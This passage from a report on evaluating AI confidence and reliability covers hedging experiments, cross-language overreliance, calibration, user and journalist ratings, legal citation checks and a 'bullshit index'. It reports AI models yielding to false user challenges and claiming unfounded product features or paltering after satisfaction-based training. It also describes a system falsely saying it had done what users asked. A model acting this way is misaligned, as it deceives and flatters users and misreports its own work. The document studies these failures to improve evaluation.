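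First-person hedges significantly improved readers' accuracy compared with no hedges, while impersonal hedges did not. However, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, so this result doesn't show that using "I" made the difference. They did differ in how much they wanted to use the system, which they rated on a five-point scale: 2.9 with first-person hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones, compared with 3.3 with no hedges. This gives some support to a company's concern that honest hedges will drive users away.

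### Doubt about answers that are right

A hedge lowers trust in every answer that carries it, including the right ones. If a model writes "probably" on 100 answers and 70 are right, readers will have more doubt about those 70 as well as about the 30 errors. Kim and colleagues' results show the effect within each of the hedged groups:

| Type of hedge | Overreliance, unhedged answers | Overreliance, hedged answers | Underreliance, unhedged answers | Underreliance, hedged answers |
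|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 56.4% | 48.0% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal | 67.2% | 52.0% | 5.2% | 16.9% |

Impersonal hedges prevented more errors than first-person hedges but also made people reject many more right answers. These results come from an exploratory analysis and are less certain than the overall accuracies. Within each group, people were about as accurate on hedged answers as on unhedged ones when right and wrong answers were combined.

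Which of the two effects is larger depends on how often the system is right. If people always reacted as they did here, a first-person hedge on every answer would improve people's final accuracy only if the system were right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. If the system were right 90% of the time, hedging every answer would reduce people's accuracy by about 2 points with first-person hedges and 9 with impersonal ones.

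Selective hedges avoid this loss. In the experiment on human–AI collaboration described earlier, people accepted far fewer wrong statements when only those statements were hedged. No real model can hedge that accurately, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what users can expect.

Readers also have to guess why a system is hedging. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the system couldn't find or understand a clear answer, but a few thought it was avoiding legal liability or trying to seem human. Someone who takes a hedge for a legal formality has little reason to check the answer. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible remedy, CLUE, which points out where pieces of evidence agree or conflict with each other or with the claim. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with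 Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, CLUE's explanations reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully than those from a simple prompt. More faithful explanations don't necessarily lead readers to make better decisions.

### Reliance across languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested 135 bilingual people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 in each group. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. They saw only the opening of a model's reply to each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

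People relied on emphatic replies ("I'm 100% sure it's...") 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues combined these rates with the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions:

overreliance risk = P(reader relies | emphatic) × P(answer wrong | emphatic)

For GPT-4o in English, this is 0.663 × 0.113, or 7.5%. In Japanese it is 0.789 × 0.149, or 11.7%. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its answers contained a weak expression of confidence, but Japanese speakers also relied on hedged replies more than English speakers did, apparently because hedges are so common in Japanese that they convey less doubt.

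The risk figure covers only emphatic answers and does not account for how common they are. GPT-4o was emphatic in 53% of its German answers and at most 41% of its Japanese ones. With a German risk of 9.6%, German speakers would accept about 5.1 emphatic errors per 100 answers, and Japanese speakers at most 4.8. This reverses the order of the two languages, although the count leaves out hedged errors, which are a greater danger in Japanese. The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. That was true in the experiment, where nobody saw the answer itself, but a real reader can sometimes recognise an absurd one.

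### Calibrated on paper, misleading in practice

A text can pass a calibration test and still lead readers to accept wrong answers and reject right ones. In the trivia experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time. Suppose a model uses that phrase for 100 answers, 70 of them right, and an evaluator gives the phrase a value of 70%, so the ECE is 0. If readers rely on 68% of the answers regardless of whether they are right, they will accept about 20 of the 30 wrong answers and reject about 22 of the 70 right ones. The reliance rate almost matches the accuracy, but readers can't use the phrase to tell which answers are right.

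Small changes of wording can also greatly affect reliance. In the same experiment, reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Someone who adds a hedge can't assume readers will lower their trust by the intended amount. Terranova and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation by Tang and co-authors as evidence that models' expressions of uncertainty can differ from what people expect.

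Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on a plain "The answer is..." even more than on an emphatic reply, so leaving out expressions of confidence is no safer than including them. An evaluator who treats plain statements as neutral will underestimate their effect on readers.

Faithful wording can also mislead readers. Yona and colleagues hold that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but most readers will probably take it to mean that the answer is likely to be true.

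### Errors that users overlook

People can miss errors even when the results are in front of them. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset and tell a system based on GPT-5.2 how to rearrange an office, restyle a loft and add buildings to a city. They counted a confabulation whenever the result conflicted with the instruction or with common sense, as when two pieces of furniture overlapped. Of the 1,612 exchanges, 437 contained a confabulation by this definition, which is much broader than the definitions based on missing knowledge.

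After each scene, participants estimated how many they had encountered.

| Scene | Median number reported | Median number in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 2 | 6 |
| Loft | 0 | 1 |
| City | 4 | 10.5 |

Most people noticed misplaced objects. In the office and city, at least 83% of those affected reported them. In the loft, 7 of the 12 people whose instructions the system misread reported the error. Some of the system's messages made errors harder to notice. In 28 exchanges, it wrongly claimed to have already done what the user wanted.

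Chen and Kristensson conclude that awareness of errors "saturates" when there are many, but the evidence is mixed. In the office and city, people who experienced more errors did not reliably report more errors, though a study of 24 participants could easily have missed a weak relationship. The median report still doubled between the office and the city. It was a third of the true median in the office and slightly more in the city.

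Forgetting may also explain part of the shortfall, because participants gave their estimates after two trials of up to four minutes each. A person might count a badly placed building once, while the logs include every failed attempt to move it. The experiment didn't vary how confident the system sounded, so it can't show whether hedges would have made people more alert.

### Who took part, and which models they used

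| Study | Participants | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 native English speakers in the US, plus 81 in a further experiment | Judging answers to exam and trivia questions | GPT-3.5, PaLM2, GPT-4o mini |
| Kim and colleagues | 404 people in the US | Answering medical questions | Copilot in Bing, July 2023 |
| Rathi and colleagues | 135 bilingual speakers | Relying on a reply or looking up the answer | GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models |
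| Chen and Kristensson | 24 people without specialist expertise | Editing virtual scenes | GPT-5.2 |

All of these models were old by late 2026. That matters most for results that depend on the models' accuracy, such as the calibration gap and the overreliance risk. Findings about how people react to "I'm not sure" may hold longer, though those reactions could change as people get used to chatbots.

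The participants were also working on tasks researchers had set, with little at stake. Kim and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms or use a system repeatedly. Their participants saw only eight answers, at most four of them hedged, which is too few to learn whether a hedge is a useful warning. A regular user has time to learn this, and might come to rely on well-placed hedges or to ignore hedges that appear on every answer.

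## What else do evaluation frameworks measure?

Many evaluation frameworks also score whether an answer cites good sources, gives enough context, reads clearly and improves when the user corrects it. Some of these scores come from a program and others from doctors, journalists or ordinary users. These raters differ in which errors they can catch, so how to interpret a score depends on who gave it.

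An early example is the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Stanford researchers released in 2022. HELM listed calibration beside accuracy, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's call to report a calibration figure beside accuracy therefore partly revives an older practice. Some tests that borrowed from HELM left calibration out. For example, the consumer group Which? partly based its test of chatbots' financial advice on HELM, but graded the answers on accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility.

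Three later frameworks rely on people. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, ask users for their impressions. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, propose a checklist called QUEST. BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports how journalists rated answers about the news. (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.)

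| Framework | Who rates | Scale | Checked against real errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Mostly a program | Differs by quality | Yes for accuracy and calibration, using questions with known answers |
| System Hallucination Scale | The user who had the conversation | Ten statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | No |
| QUEST | Usually medical experts | Mostly graded ratings, some "present" or "absent" | Depends on the study |
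| News assistants study | Journalists | No issues, some issues or significant issues | Yes, the journalists compared answers with the facts and the cited sources |

### What users perceive

The System Hallucination Scale has two statements for each of five qualities, one favourable and one unfavourable. For accuracy, they are "The response was factually reliable" and "The LLM frequently generated false or fabricated information". The user rates each from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and

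score = (rating of the favourable statement − rating of the unfavourable one) ÷ 4

Someone who agrees with the first statement (+1) and disagrees with the second (−1) gives a score of 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the overall score is the average of the five.

In the study, 193 adults with no professional experience of AI each tried two of five free chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for a total of 386 evaluations. In each 15-minute session, they asked at least three questions whose answers they could check and at least three trick questions, such as questions about people who don't exist.

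| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.34 |
| Logical coherence | 0.31 |
| Response to correction | 0.29 |
| Source reliability | 0.18 |
| Presentation (not deceptive) | 0.09 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that users were less troubled by mistakes than by the difficulty of checking sources and recognising falsehoods. The wording of the statements may explain part of the difference. Users agreed in 44% of evaluations that the model had presented false information confidently, and in 23% that it "frequently" produced false information. A single confident false claim is enough to justify agreeing with the first statement, but not the second. The favourable statement about presentation is also awkward, because it is about whether false information was easy to recognise. A user who saw no false information might give a neutral 0, and the score could then be no higher than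 0.5.

The researchers stress that the scale records perceived reliability, and that nobody has yet compared it with measured errors. Users can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot that makes convincing errors could get an excellent score. Ratings of the ten statements agreed well with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.87), but users can be consistently mistaken. Müller and colleagues propose a follow-up in which experts check the facts in at least 200 rated conversations. They say the scale needs a new name or a new structure if the correlation between its overall score and factual accuracy is below 0.20. The rated conversations were designed to provoke errors, so the absolute scores are probably lower than they would be in everyday use.

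Users may find it especially hard to judge how well a model responds to correction. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), research backed by UNESCO and University College London found that 15 models abandoned accurate answers about the climate when users challenged them. A user who believed the false claim might rate such a model highly for accepting a correction. A fair test would therefore challenge both wrong and right answers, because a model that always gives in would correct all its errors but also abandon all its accurate answers.

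### What medical experts rate

Tam and colleagues reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated medical answers, and sorted the qualities being rated into 17 dimensions. They grouped the dimensions under five principles: how good the information is, how well the model understands and reasons, how it expresses itself, whether it could cause harm, and how much people trust it. Quality of information covers seven of the dimensions, including relevance, completeness, whether the answer is up to date, and whether it stays consistent when the question is repeated or reworded.

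QUEST is a guide to planning an evaluation, so the value of a QUEST score depends on how researchers apply it. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles* had five specialists rate five models' answers about bone stress injuries on seven dimensions. The researchers removed the reference lists so that the specialists couldn't guess which model had written each answer. This was a sensible precaution against bias, but it kept the specialists from judging whether the references supported the advice.

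Studies can also follow only part of the QUEST framework. *Accuracy and Knowledge Base Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, and DeepSeek-V3*, on weight-loss surgery, states that it measured accuracy and some aspects of reasoning but not clarity or style, and that it inferred trust and confidence from the experts' other ratings. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "using QUEST" which of the 17 dimensions a study rated.

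### What journalists found in answers about the news

For the news study, 271 journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of four assistants. In May and June 2025, the assistants had answered 30 questions based on real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" The journalists looked for inaccuracy (including misquotation), poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, missing context, and editorialising (adding a view that isn't in the source). They called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

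Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with significant problems. The first three columns are calculated here from the published counts, and the first column excludes misquotations.

| Assistant | Factual errors | Sourcing | Missing context | Any significant problem |
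|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |

Gemini had by far the highest share of sourcing problems but the lowest share of significant factual errors, though its lead over Perplexity on factual errors could be due to chance. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would be about 34%.

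The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with the assistants for audiences, but the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. Project teams then reviewed every problem that a journalist had called significant. The published method doesn't describe a similar search for problems the journalists had missed. It also doesn't describe a second independent rating of each answer, so it isn't clear how often two journalists would have agreed.

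The study discusses over-confidence at length but gives no score for it. In one example, Gemini denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists "over-confident tone" as a type of error, but the main study doesn't count how many answers had it.

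Some newer tests score how models handle uncertainty. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a project in which British fact-checkers asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria, transparency, covers communicating uncertainty, citing sources and separating fact from opinion, so a chatbot could lose marks for failing at any of the three. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models on questions about British government services and separately measured factuality, how often the models abstained and how long their answers were. Length matters because readers tend to trust longer explanations more.

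An earlier BBC study allows a limited comparison over time. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. That drop is too large to be chance, but the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, and used free versions of the assistants, while the first used some paid ones. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

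The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a later round. It was still citing the October 2025 results at an event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Does the cited source support the claim?

A citation can be wrong even when the source is real. This matters in legal research, where lawyers have to rely on the cases they cite. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention evaluations in which leading models invented citations and court decisions and presented them with complete confidence. Specialised legal tools reduce this risk by searching a database of real law before they answer, but they can still misread a judgment or cite an irrelevant one.

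Varun Magesh and co-authors tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Checking answers only against an answer key would miss some of these errors, because a tool can state the law correctly but cite the wrong case.

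Suppose a tool makes ten legal points and cites a case for eight of them, but only six of the cases support the point. An evaluator can calculate two shares:

supported share of cited claims = 6 ÷ 8 = 75%

supported share of all claims = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

If the first share were used alone, a tool could score 100% by citing a single case for its safest point. The second share penalises missing citations, but it is too harsh if some points don't need one.

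A supported claim can also be false. If a higher court has overruled one of the six cases, the case still supports the tool's statement, but the statement is no longer good law. The news study found the same kind of error when Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. Evaluators therefore have to check separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

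Checking sources takes much more work than counting links. Someone has to open a cited judgment and read enough of it to know whether a matching sentence comes from the court's decision, a dissent or the losing side's argument. Users of the System Hallucination Scale report only whether sources were easy to verify and whether the model omitted or invented them, which doesn't require this kind of checking. Müller and colleagues warn that citations may raise a system's perceived reliability more than its actual reliability, because a citation is easier to display than to verify.

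### Indifference to truth

A model can also make claims without regard to its own confidence in them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this idea into a measure. They estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in a statement from the probability it assigns to an answer when asked about the statement in multiple-choice form. They then compare this with what the model claims in ordinary conversation, recorded as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

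Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

*r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) ÷ *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *μ*₁ is the model's mean confidence in the statements it claims are true, and *μ*₀ is its mean confidence in those it claims are false. *σ* is the standard deviation of its confidence, *q* is the share of statements it claims are true, and *r* is the correlation between its confidence and its claims. For example, a model might have 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% confidence in four statements.

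| Statements the model claims are true | *r* | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| The 90% and 80% ones | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The 90%, 80% and 20% ones | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| The 90% and 10% ones | 0 | 1 |
| The 20% and 10% ones | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined |

An index near 0 means that the claims depend closely on the model's confidence, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated to it. The model in the fourth row claims the opposite of what its confidence implies, which Liang and colleagues classify as lying, not indifference. Its index is as low as an honest model's, so readers also need the sign of *r* to tell the two apart. The last row shows a more serious gap in the measure. A model that asserts everything regardless of its confidence is the clearest case of indifference, but the formula gives it no score because there are no "false" claims to average.

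The index doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. A model that is highly confident in a false claim and asserts it gets a low index, because the assertion matches its confidence. In this respect the index resembles faithful calibration, but it records each claim as one of only two values, so it can't reward hedges such as "probably".

Liang and colleagues applied the index to small Llama models in a simulated shop. Each model had information about a product and had to help a customer who wanted a particular feature. The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

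| What the model had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Because the researchers controlled the product information, they could confirm that false claims also increased. They attribute the change to what the model reports rather than to confusion about the product. The result is strong evidence that rewarding satisfaction alone can teach a model to make unfounded claims. It is weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, which are much larger and are also trained for other goals.

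The same paper also counts four misleading styles of writing, using a language model as the judge. One is "weasel words", vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases". If the evidence is mixed, that sentence is an accurate hedge. Unless the judge also has the evidence, a test that penalises weasel words could penalise the caution that a calibration test rewards. People also found the style labels hard to apply, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

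"Paltering" is misleading someone with true statements, for example by praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. A fact-checker who looked at each claim separately would find nothing wrong. After the training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than any of the other three styles did, and its estimated harm had nearly doubled.

### What a single score hides

Merging several qualities into one score makes it impossible to tell what went wrong. Which? gave each answer up to 20 marks for each of five criteria and added the marks. An answer with 5 marks for accuracy and 20 for everything else would score 85 out of 100, the same as an answer with 17 on every criterion. Someone choosing a pension would be much safer with the second. An average lets clear, friendly writing make up for false information, and giving accuracy a larger weight only helps if someone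 can justify the weight, as with the severity weights for medical errors.

Counting answers with any significant problem avoids that trade-off but hides other differences. By that count, Gemini was the worst of the four news assistants, even though it had the lowest share of significant factual errors. It might be a reasonable choice for a reader who wants a quick fact and never opens the links, but not for a journalist who needs a source to quote. Google's engineers would also learn more from Gemini's 72% rate of significant sourcing problems than from its 76% overall rate.

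The separate scores also need different data, which limits what an evaluator can add to an existing test.

| Quality | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | An answer key or expert check, correct for the date of the answer |
| Calibration | A confidence signal and a right-or-wrong mark for each of many answers |
| Perceived reliability | Ratings from people who have used the system |
| Source support | The full text of each cited source, compared with the claim |
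| Response to correction | Justified challenges to wrong answers and unjustified challenges to right ones |
| Sufficient context | An expert's judgement of what the reader needs to know |
| Consistency | Answers to the same question on different days and in different wordings |
| Indifference to truth | The model's claims and a separate estimate of its confidence in each |
| Paltering | The information the model had, including what it left out |
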